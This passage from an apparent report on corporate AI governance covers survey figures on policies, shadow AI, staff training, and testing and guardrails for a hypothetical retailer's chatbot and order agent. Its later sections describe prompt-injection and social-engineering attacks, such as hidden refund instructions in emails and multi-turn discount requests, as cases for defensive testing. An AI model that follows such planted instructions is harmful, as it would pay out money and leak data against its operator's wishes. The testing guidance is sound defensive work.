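A sponsor's interest in selling a remedy is more likely to affect which questions it asks and which result it puts in the headline than to make the figures false. Recruitment is a more serious problem, because people who agree to answer questions about AI governance probably work at firms that take some interest in it, and ISACA, IANS, Netrio and Schellman announced their results without a response rate.

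When DSIT's researchers tested the adoption survey, some firms that did not use AI felt it wasn't relevant to them because the introduction mentioned AI. The researchers rewrote the introduction to refer to technology in general, and in the pilot more firms seemed to see the survey as relevant. A survey that recruits people because they work on AI governance will include few firms that do not use AI.

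This may partly explain why adoption looks much higher in these surveys. Netrio found that 82% of the organisations it surveyed had AI in production somewhere or in widespread use, and 90% of ISACA's respondents believed that employees in their organisation used it. The breaches survey found adoption of 39% among medium-sized British firms and 45% among large ones. The surveys also differ in country and timing, and ISACA's figure would include staff who use AI without permission.

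### How many firms have an AI policy?

The best-known disagreement concerns policies. The figures below look like competing answers to one question, but each survey counted something different.

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IANS | A dedicated, stand-alone AI policy | 66% |
| Schellman | A formal AI governance policy | 57% |
| Netrio | A formal AI policy with actively enforced controls | 42% |
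| ISACA | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| RSM | Use of AI governance frameworks | 35% |
| IBM | A completed AI governance policy, among breached organisations | 32% |

Much of the gap between the ISACA and IANS figures may come from wording. In ISACA's survey, 38% of respondents reported a comprehensive policy, 30% a limited one, and 25% no active policy. The first two groups add up to 68% with some kind of policy, almost the same as IANS's 66%.

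Schellman's figures also depend on the type of policy. In its survey, 57% had a formal governance policy and 64% had an acceptable-use policy (rules for staff on which AI tools they may use, for what and with which data) that they actively communicated to employees. So at least 7% had rules for staff but no formal governance policy, and most of those would presumably say yes if asked only whether they had an AI policy.

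Suppose Brennick has a two-page document that bars staff from pasting customer data into chatbots. It doesn't cover the website chatbot or the order agent, and nobody checks whether staff follow it. Brennick could count as having a stand-alone policy in IANS's survey and a limited one in ISACA's. It would not count as having a policy in Netrio's, because it does not enforce the rules. It would have an acceptable-use policy in Schellman's, but probably not a governance policy.

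The 35% figure in RSM's *Accelerating AI governance* (2026) measures the use of AI governance frameworks, not company policies. RSM's examples are external frameworks, such as NIST's and ISO's. TechInformed reported that only 35% of executives had "formal AI governance frameworks", which could suggest that the other 65% had no formal governance, but a company can have a thorough policy without following NIST's framework. RSM's closest measure of policies is the 44% that had established principles or guidelines for developing and using AI.

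IBM's figure usually appears the other way round, as the 68% of organisations without an AI governance policy. Emerging Europe splits this into 35% with no policy and 33% still developing one. Some of those still developing a policy might have told ISACA that they had a limited one. The trade site Cybersecurity Dive describes what seems to be the same result as a lack of governance processes to limit shadow AI, a narrower failing. A company could have rules for its customer chatbot but no process for finding out which AI tools its staff use.

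Studying only breached organisations could also skew the result in either direction. Firms with weak governance may suffer more breaches, which would make policies look rarer than they are. But larger firms report more attacks and are more likely to have policies, which could make policies look more common than they are. In the British breaches survey, 69% of large firms had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of micro businesses.

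Some of IBM's percentages cover only part of its sample. For example, IBM reports that 92% of organisations lacked proper AI access controls, but that figure covers only the roughly one in five where attackers had breached an AI model or application. This group of about 120 organisations is too small and too unusual to represent companies in general.

The ISACA and IBM surveys show opposite trends. ISACA's figure for comprehensive policies rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Over the same period, IBM's figure for breached organisations without a completed policy rose from 63% (IBM, 2025) to 68%. IBM studies a new set of breaches each year, and a five-point change between two samples of about 600 could easily be due to chance. RSM found growth in every AI governance practice it asked about, which supports ISACA's result. More firms probably have policies than a year ago, but these surveys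 don't show how many more.

Between half and two thirds of American firms with several hundred staff or more probably had some written rules on AI by mid-2026. Perhaps two in five had a comprehensive policy or enforced one. None of these surveys gives a separate figure for firms with 50 to 249 employees. DSIT's adoption research included interviews with 100 British businesses in the spring of 2025, and very few had any policy on using AI responsibly. Larger firms were more likely to have one or to be writing one. However, many of the businesses interviewed did not use AI, and the interviews are more than a year old.

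### Confidence about passing an audit

Almost all of these figures depend on people describing their own employer. DSIT's technical report warns that organisations may give answers that reflect well on them, although it has no direct evidence of how often this happens in its survey. DSIT promises respondents anonymity to reduce the problem, but anonymity doesn't help when respondents don't know the answer. In the breaches survey, 22% of businesses could not say whether they had cyber insurance, even though interviewers had asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security.

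In Schellman's survey, 74% of respondents believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, but only 27% described their governance programme as fully mature. Schellman presents this gap as overconfidence, claiming in its headline that only 27% "actually are" ready. But both figures are self-reported, since nobody audited these companies, and a company could pass an audit without having a fully mature programme.

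Schellman's other figures give better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents reported having a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% thought they could pass an audit without one. A company without an AI policy would fail an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which requires one. The survey did not specify which audit, so some respondents may have had an easier one in mind.

Schellman's 74% is compatible with a seemingly opposite result from Grant Thornton, which sells accounting and advisory services. Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders in early 2026, and 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. A manager who was fairly confident would belong to both the 74% and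 the 78%. The respondents also differed. Schellman asked people who work on AI governance, so many were assessing their own work.

The likely direction of the error depends on the question. Respondents have a reason to overstate practices that sound responsible, so the reported shares are probably too high. They have less reason to invent a failing, which makes the 35% of breached organisations that admitted having no AI policy easier to believe. Respondents may also not know about shadow AI, so reported adoption may be too low.

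### What companies publish

Researchers can look at what companies disclose instead of relying on survey respondents. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO have a dataset on what 2,972 companies disclose about AI. Outsiders can check a public statement but not an anonymous survey answer. But companies choose what to publish and may still describe their practices too favourably.

Missing information is harder to interpret. A company that has published nothing about human review of its AI may have no review, or it may have a good process it has never described publicly. Staff rules are usually internal documents, and some details are better kept private. For example, if Brennick announced that its agent paid refunds of up to €50 without approval, it would invite false claims within that limit.

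Private mid-sized firms tend to publish less than large listed companies about how they are run, so counting undisclosed practices as missing would make them look worse than they are. Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is, because it can publish AI principles that nobody there follows. More disclosure from one year to the next may only mean that investors have started asking about AI.

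## What do acceptable-use policies say, and do staff follow them?

An acceptable-use policy is meant to manage the risks that depend on employees, such as what they paste into a chatbot and what they do with its answers. A few companies publish theirs. GitLab, a software company, puts much of its staff handbook online, including its general rules for computer use and some team guidance on AI. Voyager Technologies, an American space and defence company, has a one-page *AI Tools Usage Policy*. Companies that publish their rules probably take more care over them than most, and both of these employ many engineers, so other firms, such as a lighting retailer, may well have vaguer policies.

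### What the usual clauses cover

A policy that restricts AI has to define it. The National AI Centre's *AI policy guide and template* (2026), from the Australian government, offers example wording that any organisation can use as a baseline. An earlier version, the National AI Centre's *AI Policy* (2025), covers chatbots and AI features inside other software, but not spreadsheet formulas or simple if–then macros. At Brennick, the policy would cover the summary button in the customer-records package, though the staff who click it may not think of it as AI. Under the template, anyone who is unsure should ask the policy's owner, so a firm that adopts it needs to appoint one.

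Hong Kong's privacy regulator has a checklist for employers (PCPD, *Fostering AI Security*, 2025), and one of its key points is to specify which tools staff may use (Walsh, *PCPD's Checklist on Use of GenAI at Work*, 2025). Voyager names five, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and bars personal accounts for company work. The ban keeps company data out of accounts that the firm cannot inspect, or close when somebody leaves. But for three of the five tools, each employee has to find and switch off a data-sharing setting, and some will forget. Voyager's administrator manages the two Google tools centrally, which is safer.

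fortrabbit's *AI tool usage policy*, from a web-hosting company, instead tells staff to use "reputable" tools and evaluate their security first. Developers at a hosting company may be able to do that. Most of Brennick's sales staff could not.

The data that staff may enter often depends on the tool. GitLab sorts its data into colour-coded classes, and its *AI tool selection*, written for support staff, approves Claude for "orange" data but never for "red" data, which includes customers' personal details and login credentials. It lists another assistant, which has direct access to GitLab's own projects, as safe for customer data. Voyager likewise bars confidential client data and personal information from any tool not explicitly approved for that type of data. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they rely on employees to recognise sensitive data. A Brennick employee who wants help answering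 a complaint might delete the customer's name but leave in her order number, street and an account of how she broke her hip, which could still identify her.

Lists of forbidden uses tend to focus on deliberate misconduct. fortrabbit prohibits fraudulent or misleading content, and GitLab's general policy bans illegal activity and harassment. A well-meaning employee is more likely to cause trouble by using an approved tool for the wrong task, as when Brennick's HR department asks the staff assistant to rank CVs. That could make Brennick the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. Nothing on Voyager's page would prevent this, because its prohibitions concern data, accounts and settings. A company has to anticipate such uses and list them individually.

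Voyager also tells staff to verify AI-generated content before using it in production or sending it outside the company. Elliot Forbes's rules for one GitLab team require all code to go through the standard review, whether or not AI helped write it. Both rules are meant to catch mistakes that look plausible. But Voyager's wording doesn't clearly cover internal work, so an employee could rely on a faulty AI summary of a shipping contract without breaking the rule.

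In its disclosure rules, the GitLab team asks people to tell collaborators when AI "meaningfully contributed" to a document, design or piece of code. A colleague who knows AI was used can check more carefully for invented references. But people decide for themselves what counts as meaningful, and the rule doesn't mention customers.

GitLab keeps a list of pre-approved small programs and browser extensions and has a process for requesting others. Reviewers lean towards refusing a request if the company already has an enterprise product for the same job, and they can later remove a program they decide is unsafe. This reduces the risk from unvetted tools, but the process doesn't cover new uses of approved software. For example, HR could start ranking CVs with an approved assistant without filing a request.

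The policies differ most on penalties. GitLab can dismiss people who break its policy, while Voyager's page mentions no penalty. According to a summary by the University of Hong Kong, the Hong Kong checklist advises employers to state the consequences of violations and to have staff report AI incidents, including cases where someone has put personal data into a tool without permission. These two recommendations conflict, because the person most likely to know about a leak is the one who caused it and could be punished for it. A firm could reduce the conflict by promising leniency to anyone who promptly reports their own mistake.

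### How firms enforce the rules

Staff can still open a website that a written policy forbids, so some firms add technical controls. IANS's survey of security chiefs gives the most detailed breakdown of these controls.

| Control | Share of companies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal register of approved AI tools | 60% | Tools that nobody declared |
| Periodic audit or recertification of the AI inventory | 23% | Changes between audits |
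| Web filtering, or a cloud access security broker (software that checks traffic to online services), to detect and block unauthorised AI sites | 56% | New sites and personal phones |
| Regular review of device or network logs for AI use | 29% | Use on devices the firm does not manage |
| Data-loss rules that flag sensitive data going to AI tools | 28% | Sensitive text with no recognisable pattern |

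Suppose a Brennick sales manager tries to paste a list of 300 customers into her personal chatbot account. A web filter can block the site if its address is on a list of AI sites. But if Brennick's approved assistant uses the same address, a simple filter will let her through, and Brennick will need a product that can tell company accounts from personal ones. Data-loss software examines the text itself. It can easily detect 300 email addresses, but it may not flag a paragraph about next year's prices as confidential. If both controls fail, the network logs may still show that her laptop visited the site, provided somebody checks them, but none of these measures works if she photographs the list with her own phone.

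The IANS figures suggest that many firms don't check whether staff follow their policies. At least 27% of the companies block or detect AI sites without regularly reviewing logs, so they may not notice what gets past the filter. Registers may also be out of date, because software vendors add AI features all the time and at most two in five of the companies that keep a register recheck it periodically.

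Some checks are easy enough for an IT team of nine. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a trade-press article on IBM's breach study, suggests searching single sign-on records and expense claims for unbudgeted AI subscriptions. Single sign-on records show which outside services staff log in to with company accounts. Closer monitoring raises privacy questions. GitLab tells staff that it may monitor both work and personal use of its equipment, except where local law prohibits this.

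### How many firms train their staff?

Technical controls can't determine whether an answer is right or whether a task is suitable for AI, so firms also depend on training. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 33% of respondents said their organisation trained all employees on AI, up from 22% in 2025. HRD's *'Significantly lacking'* reports that 32% of organisations in the 2025 poll trained nobody.

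The figure for the American mid-market is higher. RSM US's *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that 51% of executives surveyed in January said their company trained staff on responsible AI use and development, up from 36% a year earlier. The Canadian figure was 54%. Question wording probably explains part of the difference from ISACA's figure, since a company that trains only its developers could answer yes to RSM and no to ISACA. RSM also noted that the smaller companies in its sample, a group that would include Brennick, appeared to lag behind larger ones in AI governance.

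Employees describe less training than executives do. The careers website Resume Now surveyed 1,020 workers in May 2026. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports that only 19% of them had received comprehensive training with time set aside for it, and 21% had clear guidelines for their role. The survey doesn't contradict RSM's, because these workers were not necessarily at mid-sized firms and "comprehensive" excludes more basic training. But it suggests that much of the training firms report is short or general.

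All of these surveys count training, but none measures whether it changes behaviour. A general talk about confidentiality would count, although an employee who has to answer a complaint would probably learn more from practising on a real email and seeing which details to remove. Voyager offers staff AI office hours on Tuesdays and Thursdays but hasn't set the times yet.

### How much AI use is unapproved?

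Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) surveyed 292 senior executives and a separate group of office workers. It found that 52% of the workers admitted using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts, while 90% of the executives were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools its staff used. Okta, which sells software for controlling access, calls this overconfidence. That is probably right, but a company can know about unapproved use and tolerate it, and the two groups may have worked for different companies.

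Resume Now's figure is higher still, with 76% of workers using AI tools they had found themselves. Many of them may not have broken any rule, because 41% of the workers surveyed said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance. HRD also describes a survey for the software company PagerDuty in which roughly a third of office professionals had put customer or financial data into public AI tools. That is more worrying than unapproved use alone, since an employee who asks an unapproved chatbot to reword a job advert risks very little.

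Monitoring software doesn't rely on people's memory or honesty. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* cites data from Netskope, a security company, in which the average organisation had 223 incidents a month of users sending sensitive data to AI apps, and the top quarter had 2,100. The 223 is presumably the median, because the top quarter's figure would put the mean at 525 or more. The count also depends on how many staff an organisation has and how strictly it sets its filters. TechRadar's *Average organization now reporting over 200 GenAI-related data policy violations each month* adds that staff often sent source code, credentials and regulated data to personal accounts in breach of company policy.

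Rising AI use doesn't necessarily mean that more employees are breaking the rules. Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Surges as Top Insider Threat* (2026) cites an annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon, in which the share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, treats this as evidence of shadow AI, but the figure would also count employees who regularly use approved assistants.

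### What IBM's 43% measures

The most widely quoted figure on shadow AI comes from IBM's study of breached organisations and rose from 20% in the 2025 report to 43% in the 2026 report. Published accounts differ on what it is a percentage of. Cybersecurity Dive calls it the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI, while Callahan (2026), in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, calls it the share of all security breaches. ComplexDiscovery gives it as a share of the 602 organisations sampled. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) doesn't specify. IBM's own press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), omits the figure.

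The share of companies that have had a security incident involving shadow AI can be much larger than the share of incidents that involve it. Suppose 100 companies each have ten security incidents in a year, and 43 of the companies have one that involves shadow AI. Then 43% of companies have had such an incident, but only 4.3% of incidents involved shadow AI.

The confusion goes back at least to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. A chart there shows that when asked "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?", 20% of the organisations surveyed said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. Yet the accompanying text says that shadow AI incidents accounted for 20% of breaches. The question covered any incident at the organisation, which need not have been the breach that brought it into the study. If IBM asked the same question in 2026, the safest reading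 is that 43% of organisations that had suffered a breach, rather than 43% of all companies, also reported at least one incident involving shadow AI.

The rise is too large to dismiss as chance, even though IBM studies different organisations each year. Better detection could account for some of it. But even if every organisation that was unsure in 2025 had had an incident, that year's figure would have been only 31%.

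Respondents may also have become more willing to call unapproved use an incident. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'* reports that a survey of 1,042 IT and security professionals by Check Point, another security company, counted unauthorised AI use as an incident in itself. In IBM's 2026 study, 49% of shadow AI incidents led to the loss or compromise of data, so about half apparently did not.

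IBM's figures for IT approval appear to cover only part of its sample. *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (Security Management, 2026) reports that the share of organisations requiring IT approval before deploying AI fell from 45% to 38%. In the 2025 report, however, the 45% was a share of the 37% of organisations that had AI governance policies, or about 17% of the full sample. *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) describes the 38% as a share of organisations "enforcing AI governance", which suggests a similar restriction. If that means the 32% with a finished policy, the share of all breached organisations requiring strict approval fell from about 17% to 12%.

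On that reading, each percentage comes from only about 200 organisations, and a seven-point difference between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. IBM's figure for staff training fell from 36% to 30%, but that drop has the same weakness, so it is poor evidence against the growth that ISACA and RSM found.

Few-Wiegratz, writing for a company that sells governance software, links the fall in approval processes to the rise in shadow AI. But the option in IBM's 2025 survey was "strict approval processes for AI deployments". Brennick could have strict approval for its order agent and not check which chatbots its sales staff use.

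### Why staff use unapproved tools

Surveys are better for counting unapproved use than for explaining it. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 experienced professionals in fields such as law and healthcare between July and September 2024, choosing people under heavy pressure to comply with rules. The interviewees shared most of the worries companies have, including leaks and wrong answers. One management consultant compared using a chatbot to throwing trade secrets into a black box.

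They used the tools anyway and improvised precautions. Some deleted real names or kept their prompts vague, and many treated every answer as an unverified draft. An analyst complained that this checking only added to the workload. A company lawyer described working in a "gray area" because the employer had no formal AI policy. Hu and colleagues found that a lack of specific guidance and training limited how well these precautions worked. People like these needed to know which data they could use in which tool, and a warning that chatbots can leak data would add little.

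The study is more than two years old, its sample is small and unusual, and it didn't measure how often people broke a rule. A warehouse supervisor at Brennick may never have thought about leaks and use a free chatbot because it was the first one he found.

### Do bans drive AI use underground?

Harish Peri, who manages AI security at Okta, says outright bans tend to backfire by pushing employees' AI use further out of view. HRD's report of his claim includes no supporting data. The mechanism is plausible, because an employee who finds a site blocked on her laptop can open it on her phone. It is also hard to test with the usual tools, because monitoring software on company laptops would record a drop in AI use whether staff had given up chatbots or switched to their phones. A company could easily conclude that its ban had worked when it hadn't.

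Many advisers recommend giving staff an approved tool instead, but Resume Now's survey shows that this doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the survey, 76% of workers had used AI tools they found themselves, while 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free, public ones. Even if that entire 52% had found their own tools, the remaining 24 percentage points must have come from the other 48% of workers, whose employers presumably supplied something better. So at least half of that group also used tools they found themselves.

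The same figures don't show whether approved tools make workers less likely to use their own. The effect could be large, with half of the workers who are well supplied with approved tools using their own and all other workers doing so, or there could be no effect, with 76% of each group using their own. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that approved tools were the cause, because companies that pay for AI tools may also have stricter rules and more training.

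Supplying a good assistant is still probably better for Brennick than relying on a ban. Every employee who switches to it moves some company data into an account that Brennick's contract covers, even if others don't switch. A ban helps only to the extent that staff obey it. Blocking particular sites makes more sense once staff have an alternative, especially for services that train on users' data. To check whether the combination works, Brennick could survey staff anonymously before and after the change, asking about use on phones as well as laptops.

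## What testing and technical limits do firms apply?

Rules for staff do little to control Brennick's website chatbot, because no employee reads its answers before customers do. They do even less to control the order agent, which can cancel an order without anyone's approval. For systems like these, a firm depends on testing before launch and on limits built into the software, but most companies appear to do little testing and set few limits.

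A laboratory tests only the model, so it can't check whether Brennick's chatbot gives customers the right returns deadline. An application test covers the whole system, including the firm's instructions, documents and filters. Goh and colleagues treat the application as a black box, which means the tester sends questions as a customer would and judges only the replies. A wrong answer counts as a failure whether the model made a mistake or the lookup fetched an old policy.

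### Testing a chatbot step by step

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore agency behind the governance framework for agents, also publishes a detailed, voluntary testing guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The guide covers applications built on large language models (LLMs) and lists five common risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a system misbehave.

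Brennick's chatbot makes no decisions about people, so its developers can give bias the lowest priority. Inaccuracy is the highest priority because a wrong answer about fitting a light above a shower could kill a customer, although most wrong answers about returns would cost somebody only a few euros.

IMDA advises firms to set a pass mark before testing, so that nobody lowers it after seeing the results, and to document the evidence for any later change. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, it recommends accepting no failures on the test set. Brennick might require 99% correct answers on deliveries and returns, and no failures on electrical safety or other customers' data. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses to prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Few real customers write such prompts, so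 routine questions about returns would need a higher pass mark.

Next, the developers write the test prompts. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Brennick's best source is its own inbox, because real customers misspell product names and ask two things at once. Developers can also have a model write questions from the returns policy. One Singapore tester used a model this way for a road safety chatbot. These questions may copy the policy's wording, though, and so be easier than real ones. The set also needs questions that the chatbot should decline, such as a request for legal advice.

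Public test sets are a poor substitute for a firm's own tests. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate sets of hostile prompts. They concluded that the way the interviewees thought about risk led them to overlook how a model would be used and by whom. For example, a public set is unlikely to include a prompt from an electrician with a trade account asking what discount a rival gets.

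Then the team attacks the chatbot. Fourtitude, a company that builds customer service chatbots for South-East Asia, gave its testers 68 questions on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The testers used language models to expand these into 680 hostile prompts, then applied ten attack techniques to them. Brennick would start with questions about discounts, refunds and other people's orders. Some attacks need a whole conversation, such as a long story about a ruined birthday that ends with a request for a discount. An afternoon of such testing would probably have exposed the weakness in the car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. Before trying to get past the model's own refusals, Brennick should check its supplier's terms, which restrict such tests.

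A program can score replies by searching for "30 days", but it would pass a reply claiming that the limit of 30 days doesn't apply to lamps. Many testers therefore use a second language model as a judge, which needs a precise question. If the chatbot invents a free collection service for returned goods, which Brennick's policy doesn't mention, a judge that checks whether the policy contradicts the reply will pass it, while one that checks whether the policy supports the reply will fail it. Testers call both checks "faithfulness", so a firm buying a testing tool has to find out which check the tool performs.

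Model judges also make mistakes, so a person has to compare a sample of their verdicts with the replies. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a trial, run with IMDA, in which specialist testers examined 17 companies' applications. Model judges and human reviewers each did some of the scoring in 13 or 14 of the 17 projects. The test of Changi Airport's chatbot also measured how often it refused questions it should have answered. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

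When an answer fails, the developers check the system's intermediate steps to find the cause. If the lookup fetched an old returns policy, rewording the system prompt won't help. At Changi General Hospital, an application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. Its testers scored the facts it extracted separately from its recommendations, so they could see which step went wrong. Checking intermediate steps can also reveal when an application fetched an irrelevant document but still answered correctly by luck.

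After changing the system prompt, Brennick should run the full test set again, because an instruction that fixes one fault can cause another. IMDA gives the same advice for a new model, a new feature or a new connection to other software. It also recommends scheduled tests with a smaller set, which could catch an unannounced change by a supplier or vendor.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose one in 1,000 of the chatbot's conversations contains a serious error. The chance that 100 independent tests all go well is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so 100 tests have only a 9.5% chance of showing the error. Brennick would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a month, customers would encounter the error about 20 times each month.

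| True failure rate | Chance that 100 tests show it | Chance that 1,000 tests show it | Chance that 3,000 tests show it | Failures in 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 26% | 2 |

Passing every test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If 100 tests show no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean nearly 600 bad conversations a month.

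Even specialists sometimes miscalculate how many prompts a test needs. If a model fails 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. A guest article in the pilot's report puts the number at about 10,000, and IMDA's guide repeats that figure, but 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble a random sample of real conversations, but testers can do much better by targeting likely faults. Suppose all the chatbot's errors concern sale items, which come up in 1% of conversations, and one in ten of those conversations goes wrong. Then 29 prompts about sale items have a 95% chance of finding the fault. This is why 30 to 50 prompts can be enough for a narrow topic. Testers must first think to check sale items, so an hour with the customer service team may be more useful than another thousand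 general questions.

Reading a chatbot's replies to 3,000 test prompts takes a person 50 hours at one a minute. A model judge is faster, but a person still has to check the replies it flags. If it flags three real failures and also wrongly flags 2% of the good replies, the person has to sort through about 60 false alarms to find the three failures.

### How many firms test?

The IANS survey of 113 security chiefs suggests that few companies do adversarial testing of their AI systems. Only 16%, or about 18 companies, used red-teaming and adversarial testing designed for AI. Another 71% had not yet done any, and 37% said it wasn't currently a priority. The remaining 13% may have tested once without making it a regular practice, or may not have known whether their company had tested.

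These figures cover only simulated attacks, so a company that reviewed its chatbot's answers every week but never tried to trick it would belong to the 71%. IANS also doesn't separate companies that built their own applications from those that only bought a chat assistant and so have less to test. But the survey leaves out companies without a security chief, which probably test less.

In the Singapore pilot, testing took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks for many of the projects, and hundreds of hours for a few. Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Unless the testers targeted likely faults, a set of 300 would have about a 26% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases. In 13 of the 17 projects, teams struggled to find or create suitable test data.

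The companies in the pilot included banks, a hospital and an airport operator, so the hours are only a rough guide for a lighting retailer. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, its non-profit subsidiary, did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot doesn't show how many of the applications had serious faults. The two bodies have continued the scheme since July 2025 as a standing programme that matches companies with testers, according to the OECD policy database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

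Some firms may also skip the planning that should come before testing. In an impact assessment, a company works out whom a system could harm, how badly, and what to do about it. For Brennick's chatbot, this could be a two-page document that also serves as the list of harms to test for. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) found that 72% of 2,972 companies did not report any impact assessment for AI. The figure comes from public disclosures, so the true share without an assessment is probably lower. Assessments of effects on human rights or the environment were even rarer.

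### What guardrails add

Firms test to find faults before launch and use guardrails to try to stop those that remain. In the IANS survey, 19% of companies had ways to detect and defend against prompt injection, and 15% filtered outputs or used other response guardrails. These figures may understate how many companies have some protection, because suppliers run their own filters, which security chiefs might not count. However, a supplier's filter won't catch a chatbot offering an unauthorized 40% discount.

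An input filter typically scores each message for how much it resembles an attack and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's 20,000 monthly conversations are attacks, and the filter catches 18 of them but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 200 honest customers. Blocking that many customers would be justified if the chatbot could reveal home addresses, but not if the worst an attacker could get was a rude reply.

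Narrow rules often work better for a firm's own concerns. Brennick's application could block any reply containing a discount code that isn't on the current list. This takes a few lines of code and rarely blocks a legitimate answer, but it wouldn't catch a discount described in words, so Brennick would still need to test for that. IMDA suggests running tests with and without a component to see what it contributes. If the chatbot passes only when the filter is on, Brennick should be careful about changing the filter.

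### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent needs limits on its actions as well as its words. Brennick's agent logs in to the order database with a machine identity, an account or key that belongs to a program instead of a person. A developer in a hurry might give it a copy of his own administrator key, which would let it delete orders or read the payroll. A separate account could limit it to looking up orders, changing delivery dates and requesting small refunds.

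Few companies seem to manage these accounts closely. IANS found that 21% kept a dedicated inventory of them, 14% included them in regular access reviews and 13% had defined processes for creating and retiring them. So at least a third of the companies with an inventory left these accounts out of their access reviews. IBM found that 92% lacked proper AI access controls, but it counted only organisations that had already suffered a breach of their AI. If Brennick dropped the agent after a six-month trial and nobody cancelled its key, anyone who found the key in an old file could still issue refunds. Companies have used such accounts for decades for jobs like overnight backups, but the agent, unlike a backup program, reads emails from strangers.

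Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) discuss a common standard for connecting models to other software in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*. Reviewing earlier research, they note that role-based permissions and audit logs provide baseline protection but do not actively guard against prompt injection. For example, an agent with permission to pay refunds can still pay one in response to a fake request.

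Permissions limit the damage if the firm sets them with an attacker in mind. If the only limit is €50 per refund, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions to issue 200 refunds of €50, or €10,000 in total. Without relying on the model to recognise the trick, Brennick's code could also cap the daily total, pay refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and block a second refund on the same item.

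IMDA describes a test for this kind of attack in which the team lists every outside source the system reads, plants hidden instructions in a few harmless-looking items, and then gives the system an ordinary task. Brennick could send emails containing hidden refund instructions to a copy of the agent connected to made-up orders. Its developers need to check both whether the model submits the refund requests and whether the code blocks them. If the model ignores the hidden text every time, the emails won't test the code, so the developers should also send forged refund requests directly to the code.

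The guide mainly covers applications that answer questions or summarise documents, and IMDA plans to add tests for agents later. IMDA's separate framework for agents gained real-world case studies in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

### Why testing gets squeezed

A firm can have the skills to test its software and still test too late. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, several of them university researchers. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. A serious finding that late means expensive rework and a missed launch date, so managers have a reason not to want one.

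Some managers interfered with testing. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team, working on weather software, found a way to shut off the sensors feeding the AI system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and angry managers ordered the attacks to stop. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst.

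Red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers who worked closely with the developers tended to attack where the developers expected it. Most of the testers didn't rely on automated tools because they found them inaccurate or unsuited to their work.

The interviews show how testing can fail, but not how often. The sample is small, most participants worked on AI products at technology companies or studied red-teaming, and Chinese rules on banned content shaped some of the work. One tester's job was to check whether a chatbot would repeat any of several thousand forbidden terms. But companies outside China also face pressure to launch on time, and that pressure may be stronger where one person is the tester, developer and project manager.

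Brennick could reduce the problem by testing an early version of the chatbot, while changes are still easy. It could also ask customer service staff to run some of the attacks, since they know what customers try and didn't write the code. Whoever promised the launch date shouldn't decide whether the chatbot has passed.

### Can a firm rely on its supplier's tests?

Leaving testing to the supplier makes the most sense for general dangers, such as weapons advice or hate speech. Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Nine IT staff at a lighting company can't match that, and it would be wasteful for thousands of companies to repeat the same tests.

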